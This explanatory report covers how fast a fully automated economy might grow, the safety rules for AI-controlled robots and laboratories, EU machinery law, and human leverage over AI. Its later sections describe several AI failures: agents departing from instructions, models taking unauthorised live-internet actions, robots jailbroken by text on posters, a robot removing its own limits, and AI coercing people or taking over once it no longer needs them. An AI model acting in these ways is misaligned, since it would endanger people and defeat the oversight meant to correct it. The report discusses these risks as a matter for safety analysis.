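American manufacturing provides a rough value for a. Davidson and Hadshar put its annual output at $2.6 billion and its capital at $5.4 billion, a ratio of 0.48. They must mean trillions, since Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion in his technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The error does not affect the ratio.

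| Share reinvested (s) | Yearly wear (d) | Growth rate (g) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 48% | 1.4 years |
| 100% | 10% | 38% | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 10% | 14% | Just under 5 years |
| 20% | 10% | −0.4% | Never |

The bottom row is close to the present economy. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Owners have little reason to reinvest more because there would be no one to staff the extra factories, a constraint that robots would remove.

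The rule also helps with an inconsistency in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. They give the initial doubling time as about a year in the main text, but conclude in the appendix that it is likely to be "a few years". The longer figure fits better once people consume part of the output. Davidson and Hadshar also note that products in high demand, such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, have doubled about every two years. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the makers of those products could draw on a much larger economy for materials and workers, an option that an entire economy would not have.

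Other models of full automation give similar results. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh in which machines take over all work within 20 years, after which output grows by 18% a year. At that rate, output doubles in about four years.

### Do later doublings take less time?

The growth rule treats a as fixed, but manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. A learning curve describes how many times production must double before the cost halves. If robots and factories cost half as much, the same investment buys twice as many, and the growth rate roughly doubles. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates from several industries:

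| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. Chips are a well-known exception. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot stock doubles one to five times for each doubling of its growth rate.

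Davidson and Hadshar then extend the curve as far as the planet allows. If 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth powered robots that each used 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be about 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids built so far, or thirty doublings. If the cost halves every five doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to a few days. If the cost halves every three doublings, the doubling time falls to a few hours, and all thirty doublings take about six years. If the cost halves with every doubling, the doubling time falls to less than a second, which is absurd and shows how unsafe it is to extend a learning curve so far. They also warn that factories or infrastructure may follow a slower curve than robots and slow everything else down.

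*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses the same kind of growth rule and reaches an even more extreme result. If *a* keeps rising as a fixed power of output, output becomes infinite within a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the useful question is where physical limits would stop the acceleration.

Binder estimates one such limit in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A power supply can't reproduce until it has generated as much energy as went into building it, which takes today's solar panels about a year. He designed a much lighter solar power system, built to last one year instead of 25, that could do this in about ten days. Including the factories and the transport of materials, he estimates that the power system could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and he leaves open whether robots and chips,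 which have longer supply chains, could keep up. Doubling in weeks therefore seems physically possible, but no one has shown how to build an industry that does it.

### Counting every supplier

A more basic weakness of the 0.48 figure is that it leaves out the mines, power stations and builders that manufacturers depend on, which would have to grow as well. A hypothetical economy with two industries, one making machines and one generating electricity, shows how much this can matter. Making one machine a year takes half a machine's worth of equipment and 0.2 units of electricity, and supplying one unit of electricity a year takes three machines' worth of equipment. If only the machine makers had to grow, they could double in about four months. But each machine made per year also requires 0.6 machines' worth of power stations, which brings the total to 1.1 machines' worth of equipment. The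 whole economy therefore grows at a rate of 1/1.1, or 0.91, a year and takes about nine months to double.

Binder did this calculation for the whole American economy. He used an input-output table, a statistical table of what each industry buys from every other industry. The latest detailed American tables describe 402 industries in 2017, of which his technical series could use 398. The calculation rests on one equation:

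x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. A gives the materials and services that each industry uses up, D the equipment it needs to replace what wears out, and B the equipment it must have in place for each unit of output. Nothing goes to consumers, so all output left after supplying materials and services and replacing worn-out equipment becomes new equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest growth rate, g, that all the industries can sustain together.

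Binder then added the cost of replacing workers, assuming a price of $30,000 per robot body plus the computers to run it. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds further obstacles one at a time. The doubling times below, in years, follow from its growth rates:

| Included in the calculation | Today's working hours | Factories running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
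| Paying for robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| More expensive mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consuming about half of net output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows. In the fastest-growing economy, robots make up 1.4% of output, while construction accounts for about 20% and machinery for 17%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about two years at today's working hours.

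Consumption matters much more. Binder writes in the essay that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, but this figure probably leaves out construction delays, since the technical series gives 2.2 to 3 years with everything included. Both doubling times are still shorter than the five years in the growth-rule example. One reason is that Binder takes the half from what remains after owners replace worn equipment, whereas the growth rule takes it from total output.

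### Starting from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. America has too many shops and offices, and too few steelworks and machine-tool factories, to grow that fast. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts with the actual economy, grouped into 71 industries. An imaginary planner directs investment to make it grow as fast as possible without letting anyone's consumption fall.

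Production of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts from a low level. Electricity grows the slowest of the essential industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. At today's working hours, electricity production takes 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 to double again. Running every plant around the clock cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it to about four. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions over the same few years.

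The early investment can be small. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into automated industry, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The smaller investment delays the doubling by only about seven years because the automated part of the economy reinvests everything, so its growth compounds.

Four years is fast compared with factory electrification, but the estimate assumes a planner who never builds the wrong plant. Even under wartime planning, Ford's Willow Run factory took about three years to reach full production. Binder notes that the estimate could also be too long, because by the time AI can do all this work, companies may already have built many of the factories and power stations that the model leaves out of its starting conditions.

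### Would AI that does desk work also run robots?

These calculations describe what would follow from full automation but don't estimate how likely it is. Vasco Grilo raised this objection when he reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder. The likelihood of full automation depends first on whether AI can do physical work.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every job a person can do remotely could also operate a robot, because remote work includes animation and mechanical engineering, which require an understanding of space and movement. He thinks existing hardware is good enough for much physical work, since people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and people with simple hook-shaped artificial hands can farm and weld.

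The argument is convincing about planning but less convincing about touch. A robot has a fraction of a second to correct its grip, while an animator can spend an hour correcting the movement of a hand. Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical work to be automated later than desk work, partly because robot data are scarce. AI that can do all desk work might therefore need some years of robot training before it could run a factory. That would delay the start of an industrial explosion without slowing it afterwards.

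Cost is a weaker objection than capability, since a robot that can't do an essential job never pays for itself at any price. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. At 30–50% of a person's productivity, as with UBTECH's humanoids, it would take 12 to 20 weeks.

### When some tasks stay human

Economists have a more general reason for doubt. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines and computers kept that growth going but didn't speed it up. One explanation is that production depends on many tasks, and the ones that improve slowly, which economists call weak links, hold back the rest.

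Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what happens when machines can do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stays the same. Output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here c is the automated tasks' share of all costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and any value below 1 makes every task essential.

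Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, so unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Desk work accounts for about a third, and unlimited desk work would raise output by about 19% (the paper gives 18%). These results are sensitive to σ, and at σ = 0.75 unlimited desk work would more than triple output. Still, the formula gives a good reason not to expect explosive growth from AI that works only on computers, much as Amdahl's law does for a single project.

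It is less informative about an economy with capable robots. If machines can do all but 5% of the work, the formula gives a gain of 3.6 times, whereas Binder expects output to grow twentyfold before further growth requires more workers. Most of this gap arises because the formula holds the amount of human work on the remaining tasks constant, while Binder assumes that everyone who lost another job moves into them. If people did that, there would be twenty times as much human work on those tasks, and the formula would give a gain of about 72 times.

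The disagreement about the last 5% is therefore largely about retraining. An accountant can't start rewiring buildings next week, though the AI coaching that Davidson and Hadshar describe might help her learn. However quickly people retrain, the tasks that only they can do limit how large the economy can get more than how fast it grows at the start. At one doubling a year, twentyfold growth would take a little over four years, and Binder thinks AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. If AI never learned them, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at those tasks.

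It also matters which tasks stay human. Jones and Tonetti's examples include caring for a confused patient at night, teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Only the last is close to the work of building factories. An economy could double its output of machines while still paying people to teach and nurse, although those services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Binder accepts this, which is why he measures physical output and does not forecast GDP. Jones and Tonetti forecast GDP, so part of the apparent conflict comes from measuring different things.

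*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies the objection more directly to industry, arguing that if even one essential physical task cannot be automated, human labour remains necessary however much computing power there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes human checking as the final weak link, which it argues would hold back growth even if machines did 99% of the work. By Binder's reasoning, a remaining 1% would still leave room for hundredfold growth. But checking may be harder to hand over than other tasks, because people may want to keep doing it even after machines could.

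### Two forecasts and one disagreement

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation also speeds up research. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in a newer simulation Jones presented in May 2026. RAND, using a different model, estimated that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth between 2025 and 2045.

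But growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines can eventually do every task. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research. So the main disagreement with Binder is about when, or whether, full automation will happen.

Past automation is a limited guide to that date. To measure it, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they call "heroic". Their model also spreads the benefit of new ideas across all tasks. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), objects that companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks holding them back. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects general-purpose robots around 2030, interprets Jones's figures as implying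 the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of their disagreement to this difference.

### Can tables from 2017 describe a new economy?

In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output tables, used them to forecast how much steel America would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. But people still made steel in 1950 in much the same way as in 1945.

Binder thinks estimates based on the old data are cautious, because companies chose their methods when labour was expensive. An automated mine wouldn't need meals for workers or offices for managers. It could also use older methods that need more labour and fewer machines. Applied to earlier American tables, his calculation gives a maximum growth rate that has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with equipment. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he estimates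 that better-suited methods would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, before allowing for consumption.

Other features of the tables could make Binder's result too fast. He has equipment data for only about 70 groups of industries, so he assigns every industry in a group the same amount of equipment per dollar of output. He therefore treats a chip factory, among the most expensive buildings in the world, as an average electronics plant. When a reader of the first part suggested that advanced chips might be the real limit, Binder replied that they made up too small a share of the equipment, but said he hadn't investigated the question in detail and that a broad category might hide the problem. Advanced chips may well slow the early doublings, because only a few companies can build the machines that make them.

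He also assumes that America imports nothing extra for its new factories, so it would have to make the specialised equipment it now buys abroad. The method gives broadly similar growth rates for 18 other rich countries, so the result at least doesn't depend on a peculiarity of American industry.

### Delays that happen once and delays that recur

Narayanan and Kapoor, among others, argue that adoption will be slow. Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion, and that a few more years hardly matter when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is right for one-time delays, such as the years companies need to learn to trust a new kind of robot.

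A delay that recurs with every new factory slows each doubling. In Binder's model, the economy doubles in about 11 months if factories run around the clock and there are no construction delays. If each new building tied up its materials for an average of two years before it came into use, the doubling time would rise to about 17 months. The two-year delay would add only about six months because builders would have many projects under way at once.

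The model's assumptions about queues and permits are more optimistic. Its third part leaves out the queues for transformers and turbines and counts only the time it takes to build them. That is reasonable for an economy in which transformer factories multiply along with everything else, but not for the first few years. The third part also leaves out all the time that regulators take, such as the year for permits in the substation example.

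Regulation could therefore delay the start of this growth, by banning fully automated factories, or slow every doubling, by requiring a permit for each factory. Binder doubts that bans would last, because a state or country that allowed the factories would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Nuclear power is a partial counterexample, since several rich countries have closed or refused reactors for decades while others built them. But reactors gave a far smaller advantage than the one Binder describes.

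Raw materials would also slow growth, though metals only slightly. In an economy ten times larger, miners would have to dig ore containing about 0.15% copper instead of 0.5%, which would take roughly three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. But mining is only about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

Energy is a more serious constraint. Quadrupling the economy with present methods would use up most of the world's oil, and burning coal instead would do enormous damage to the climate. If factories ran around the clock and there were no construction delays, switching to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to about 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to about 17. The solar estimate includes only four hours of storage, which Binder agrees is too little.

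### Who would want all those machines?

An economy can reinvest half its output only if someone wants what the new factories will make. Another reader of the series asked who would buy a car every other day. The reader argued that as long as people remain in control, production can't grow faster than people's desire for more things.

The objection is weak at first. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People might then want larger houses or round-the-clock personal care. Competition would also give owners a reason to reinvest. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. That would press the second country to reinvest more, even if its people would rather consume.

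People may still choose to consume most of the gains. If they consumed 80% of output, electricity in Binder's model would take almost six years to double, even without construction delays. Lower reinvestment slows every doubling because it reduces s in the growth rule.

Limited demand would matter more later. Tenfold growth takes a little over three doublings, so ordinary demand could support several years of explosive growth but probably not several decades. Thirty doublings, as in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation, would need a buyer with almost unlimited demand, such as a government in an arms race.

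## Accidents, misuse and the rules for machines run by AI agents

Putting AI in control of many more machines would create many more chances for an error to hurt someone. People often can't check a physical action before it takes effect or undo it afterwards.

A robot arm moving at a metre a second can hit a worker half a metre away in half a second, before anyone has read the plan behind the movement. A supervisor could approve plans in advance, but Zhu and Cai point out that seeing only the plan isn't enough to catch an error in a detail. They add that a supervisor who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

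Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each permitted. Suppose a laboratory agent is allowed to seal tubes and to heat them. Both are routine, so software that checks one command at a time would allow both. But a sealed tube can burst if the liquid inside gets hotter than its boiling point. To prevent this, the software would have to keep track of what the agent had already done to each tube.

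Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot could do this slowly and gently, without bumping into anyone. They argue that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm from an impact, but this injury would happen after the robot had finished moving.

### Widening authority as the evidence grows

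In their September 2026 review, Zhu and Cai propose a way to decide how much freedom to give an agent. They describe agents along three dimensions:

- **Delegated authority:** what the agent may change, and whose approval it needs.
- **Persistence over time:** how long its goals, memory and permissions last.
- **Coupling to the environment:** how directly its actions affect the world, from a simulation that someone can reset to a workplace full of people.

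An agent can rank high on one dimension and low on another. A robot that repeats one approved movement all night has little authority but acts directly on the physical world. An agent that rewrites programs on an isolated test computer may have broad authority but can't damage anything outside that computer. Zhu and Cai consider lasting permission riskier than lasting memory, because an agent that is still allowed to operate a machine next month could do so after the rules or the people nearby have changed.

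Their main finding is that agents have gained new ways to act faster than evidence has accumulated that anyone can check the results and recover from mistakes. A developer can show that an agent operates a new instrument with one good demonstration, but needs many trials to show that it recovers reliably from mistakes. One study they cite tested language-model agents on an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe. Agents that answered questions about the field well did not always run the instrument well, and some departed from their instructions, a behavior the study called "sleepwalking".

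This finding is a judgement based on studies that Zhu and Cai selected, not a measurement, and companies may have run reliability tests that they haven't published. But it fits the laboratory pilots of the Model Hardware Standard, which gave stronger evidence that agents could connect equipment than that they could handle faults.

Zhu and Cai conclude that people should give an agent more authority only as evidence grows that it stays within its limits, that someone can detect its failures, and that the system can return to a safe state. Under this principle, which they call "justified delegation", a very capable agent may deserve less authority than a narrow one if its actions are harder to check.

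One recommendation is to test agents that control physical equipment in stages. Developers start with recorded or simulated data, then use real hardware with harmless materials and strict limits. Experts then supervise real procedures, with stopping conditions set in advance. Next, developers introduce faults, such as a badly calibrated sensor, to see whether the system recovers. The agent should work alone for longer, or with more kinds of equipment, only after these tests.

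The rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and the amount needed surely depends on the possible harm. If an agent completes 300 runs without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. That rate may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a dye spill, but not if it is a toxic gas release. Evidence also goes out of date when developers change the model, and Waymo's recalls show that a fault can return after a fix.

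### One instrument in Toronto

A chemistry experiment at the University of Toronto is a good case for applying the rule. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected an agent to an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them by mass. People had prepared 28 small samples, most of them attempts to make an organic dye under different conditions. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and looked for the sample with the most dye.

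The agent could not send commands to the instrument directly. A researcher first approved the measurement method, the number of injections and the samples the agent could use, then separately switched on its permission to act. Ordinary software checked each request against these limits.

In the main part of the experiment, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software blocked or delayed 12 of them. Once, the agent tried to measure a sample before the researcher had switched on its permission. The software also stopped it from measuring a sample already in the queue and from competing with another session for the instrument. The longest the agent went without a message from a researcher was almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Its ranking of the chemicals matched one from conventional software, and chemists confirmed its interpretations.

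The experiment also exposed gaps. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the number of injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the change went into the experiment's records and bypassed the approval step. Nobody tested the emergency stop. The agent apparently never requested an unapproved method, so the experiment doesn't show whether the software would have blocked one. The software didn't judge whether an experiment was chemically dangerous.

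Applied to this laboratory, Zhu and Cai's rule would give different answers for different kinds of authority:

| Authority | Evidence so far | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which prepared sample to measure next | 20 injections within the limits, results confirmed by chemists | Allow it |
| Measuring samples overnight | One period of eight and a half hours, emergency stop untested | Test the stop first |
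| Changing its own limits | None, and a person's change bypassed the approval step | Leave this to people and add a way to approve changes |
| Choosing new reactions for a robot to prepare | None, and no check for chemical hazards | Withhold it for now |

Letting an agent choose samples requires only modest evidence, because a mistake would probably waste only a sample or some instrument time. The benefit is also modest. When Liu and colleagues replayed the data with a limited number of injections, the agent typically reached the best sample at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours. A simple optimisation program might have done as well, but they didn't test one. Letting the agent choose new reactions could save much more time but would need far more evidence.

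### Safeguards that don't depend on the model

The software checks in Toronto worked regardless of how well the agent reasoned. Factories have long used safeguards with the same advantage. One reason to keep them separate from the model is speed, as a standard way of calculating a safe distance shows. If a person walks towards a moving robot, the robot must begin its response when they are at least this far apart:

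D = h × (r + s) + v × r + b

Here h is the person's walking speed, which safety engineers usually take as 1.6 metres a second, and v is the robot's speed. The system takes r seconds to detect the person and s seconds to stop the robot, which travels b metres while braking. Suppose the robot moves at one metre a second and takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. With a sensor that responds in 0.1 seconds, D is 1.1 metres. If the system instead relied on a language model that took two seconds to recognise the person, D would be just over 6 metres, more than many workshops can spare. Real calculations add a margin for sensor errors.

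Halving the robot's speed reduces the distance with the fast sensor to about 0.6 metres, but the robot then gets less done. Engineers therefore usually combine several safeguards, each of which misses something:

| Safeguard | What it does | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Stops the machine when someone opens a guard, and prevents it from starting until the guard is closed | Harm that leaves the enclosure, such as a mislabelled chemical |
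| Force and speed limits | Make a collision less likely to injure someone | A gentle movement with a bad result, such as handing over a knife |
| List of allowed procedures | Blocks any procedure that nobody has approved | A dangerous combination of approved steps, or the right procedure on the wrong sample |
| Emergency stop | Lets a person halt the machine | Harm that nobody notices in time |
| Simulation first | Reveals many collisions and unworkable plans before anything moves | Whatever the simulation leaves out, such as foam in a protein sample |

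International guidance for robots that work beside people allows a clamping force of about 140 newtons on a hand but only 65 on the face. It also limits pressure, because a force that is harmless from a padded gripper can drive a needle through skin. Changing a safe robot's tool may therefore make it dangerous. The Model Hardware Standard puts limits in each device's driver, but as Zhu and Cai note, the driver can't verify on its own that someone entered the right ones.

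Stopping a walking robot or another machine can create a new danger. A chemical reaction, for instance, may overheat if the stop also turns off the cooling. Stopping a whole fleet is harder. Alt and colleagues warn that people may have to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut robots down. A permanent network connection would let the owner stop them all at once, but an intruder could use it too.

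Simulation protects people only if it is separate from the real equipment. Zhu and Cai cite an Anthropic report in which models under test took unauthorised actions on the live internet, in some cases because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. A similar mistake could be worse in a laboratory where the agent switches from the digital twin to the real robot by changing an address.

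Independent limits also help against people who deliberately misdirect a robot. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that robots controlled by language models are vulnerable to jailbreaking, as those models are. In jailbreaking, a user words a request so that the model ignores its safety training. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which text on posters and bags misled real robots. A speed limit in a separate controller would still hold in both cases, although Alt and colleagues worry that a robot with physical access to its own hardware could eventually remove it.

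### Remote laboratories and dangerous biology

Physical limits on machines do little to stop a customer who uses a laboratory as its owner intended but for a harmful purpose. The gravest concern is biology, where written instructions alone have rarely been enough for difficult work because much of the skill is practical and takes years to learn. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed.

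A cloud laboratory could provide some of the practical skill that inexperienced people lack, and an AI agent could help them plan and correct mistakes. Together they might let less experienced people attempt dangerous work, though how much they would help is uncertain. Cloud laboratories offer a limited range of procedures, their staff handle the materials, and their computers record every instruction. Dangerous work may therefore be harder to hide in a well-run cloud laboratory than in a private one. The risk is greater if the provider doesn't know who its customers are or what they are trying to make.

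Customer checks are meant to establish who someone is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate reason for the request. In the United States, laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, which also vets the people with access to them. Export controls restrict some shipments abroad. These rules cover particular materials and equipment, not remote experiments in general, so much of the checking depends on each laboratory's own policy.

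Laboratories can also screen the experiments that customers order. An expert might ask for an explanation if the work doesn't fit the customer's stated purpose. Checking each order separately isn't enough, because a series of harmless-looking orders could belong to a dangerous project. The reviewer needs to see the whole project, which is difficult if the customer splits the work among several companies.

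Screening is most developed among companies that make DNA to order. They compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and check the customer if there is a match. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily through an industry group, but government rules have been patchy:

- In the United States, a 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.
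- Britain issued guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary.
- In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory in the European Union.

Whether anyone screens a DNA order has depended largely on which supplier receives it. AI also makes screening harder, because it can design proteins whose sequences don't closely resemble known ones. Researchers led by Microsoft reported this weakness in 2025, after working with suppliers to fix most of it. Stronger screening would probably do more good than restrictions on laboratory robots alone, since it would also cover people who do the work by hand.

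An agent may not need a robot to act on the physical world, because it can pay a person to do a task, and no interlock would stop that. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, an online marketplace where agents can hire people for physical tasks. A study of 303 tasks on the site attributed 99 to channels designed for software and found some requests that involved impersonation or fraud. The study covered one site at one moment, so it is weak evidence of how common such requests are.

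### European machinery law

The most important new rules for accidents are in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before selling it, including foreseeable risks from the way it is meant to change as it learns.

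A machine with such "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond "its defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct it at any time, and manufacturers must ensure that learning can't change the machine's settings in a dangerous way. Software-based safety systems in such machines must record their decisions and keep the records for a year, but only so that a national authority can check that the machine complies with the law. Most machines must have an emergency stop, but only as a backup to other safeguards.

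Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor. These include safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, such as a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot when they approach. A language model that only plans the robot's work is not on the list, even though its plans could be dangerous.

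The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, would have added requirements for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the two laws overlapped confusingly. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act so that its main requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that until the Commission does so, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

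Industry welcomed the change. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer will avoid up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year. Trade unions objected. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation imagines a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record of whether the sensors or the AI model caused the failure. The confederation argues that protections against such accidents will be uncertain until 2028.

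The delay would have happened even if machinery had stayed under the AI Act's main rules, because the amendment that moved it out also postponed those rules for AI in regulated products until August 2028. Before then, from January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to prevent control system errors from creating hazards. The unions have a stronger case about the content of the new requirements, because nobody knows yet how completely the Commission will carry over the old ones.

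### Robots without a fixed task

The Machinery Regulation defines a machine mainly as a set of parts joined for "a specific application". That definition fits a metal press, which does the same job for years, better than it fits a humanoid robot, because buyers want humanoids that can learn jobs the manufacturer never thought of.

A manufacturer could define a robot's task broadly, for instance as moving objects under five kilograms inside a warehouse. But then it would have to consider everything the robot might pick up, including knives, hot drinks and bottles of acid. A narrow definition makes the risks easier to assess but the robot less useful.

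Teaching a robot a new job could also change who is legally responsible. If a customer makes a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee and that creates a hazard needing new protective equipment, the customer may take on the manufacturer's duties. A factory that downloads new skills for its robots every month might have to check each time whether it had taken on those duties.

Laboratories face a similar problem. Several machines that work together under common control can count as one machine, so an agent that reconnects the equipment in an afternoon may create a new machine under the law. The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but the exemption may not cover an off-the-shelf robot arm.

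The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, also focuses on particular uses. Its 2025 revision, the first since 2011, adds earlier guidance on robots that work beside people and new requirements for cybersecurity. It assesses the safety of the whole application, including the tool, the part and the workplace layout, rather than certifying the robot arm as safe for any use. This is sensible because the same arm can be more dangerous with a needle than with a padded gripper, but it means more assessment whenever the job changes.

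Humanoid robots need additional rules because many must keep moving to stay upright. An ISO group is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots of this kind. It could specify how a robot should stop without falling on someone, but deciding which of a thousand possible tasks the robot may do is a different problem. Alt and colleagues note that even driverless cars are simpler in this respect, because a car has to avoid touching things, while a robot has to touch them to do its job.

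Perlo and colleagues consider current robot rules poorly suited to highly autonomous machines that keep learning, and recommend compulsory testing and certification. Regulators could certify a robot for a range of tasks, with limits on force, speed, location and the objects it may handle, and require new tests only for jobs outside that range. The range they choose will affect both safety and how soon a robot can start a new job, since a robot that learns a job in a day may still have to wait a month for its assessment.

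## Human control and political power when physical work needs few people

Safety rules protect people only while people can enforce them, and part of the power to enforce them comes from the work people do. AI systems depend on people to keep the electricity on, and governments depend on people as taxpayers and soldiers. Fully automated industry could weaken this dependence, which would affect people's control of AI, the balance of power between countries, and citizens' influence over their governments.

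### AI that can't yet do without people

The worry about losing control of AI rests on this reasoning:

1. AI systems need people to mine, build, generate power and make repairs.
2. This gives people a hold over AI, because a system that wiped them out would soon stop running.
3. A fully automated industry could do the same work without people.
4. Therefore automating industry would weaken people's hold over AI.

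In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, described in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence what the end of this dependence would look like. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to run power stations, replace worn-out chips, and eventually mine quartz and build new chip factories. She thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

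The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficient AI to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra, he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years. He thinks robots will long remain too fragile and expensive to repair, and he doubts that AI will have all the practical knowledge it needs. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, he says, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable.

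The number of people needed to keep AI running may matter more than the date when it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions. An AI could hardly coerce or bribe that many people in secret, but it might manage a few hundred or a few thousand. People could therefore lose most of their leverage over AI well before it became self-sufficient. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low, because the tasks that still need people are spread around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work needs someone who is in Chile.

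Another measure, which Cotra suggests in a later post for Planned Obsolescence, is how far an industry's output would fall if everyone working in it left. In every major industry today, it would fall to zero. An industry reaches what she calls "parity" when losing the people would do less damage than losing the AI, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. She expects that if the industries that make and power AI chips reached supremacy, every country would also depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

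AI currently depends on tens of millions of workers, but this probably gives people less control over it than the number suggests. An engineer at a power station also supplies hospitals and homes, so she can't easily cut off electricity to AI alone, and she may not know that anything is wrong. Dependence also deters an AI system only if it plans far enough ahead to take its own power supply into account.

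### Harm without robots

Davidson and Hadshar warn in a note for Forethought that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many ways of taking over depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control. But an AI could also take over without that infrastructure, by attacking computer systems or by persuading or paying people to act for it. AI agents already pay people to act for them on the marketplace RentAHuman.

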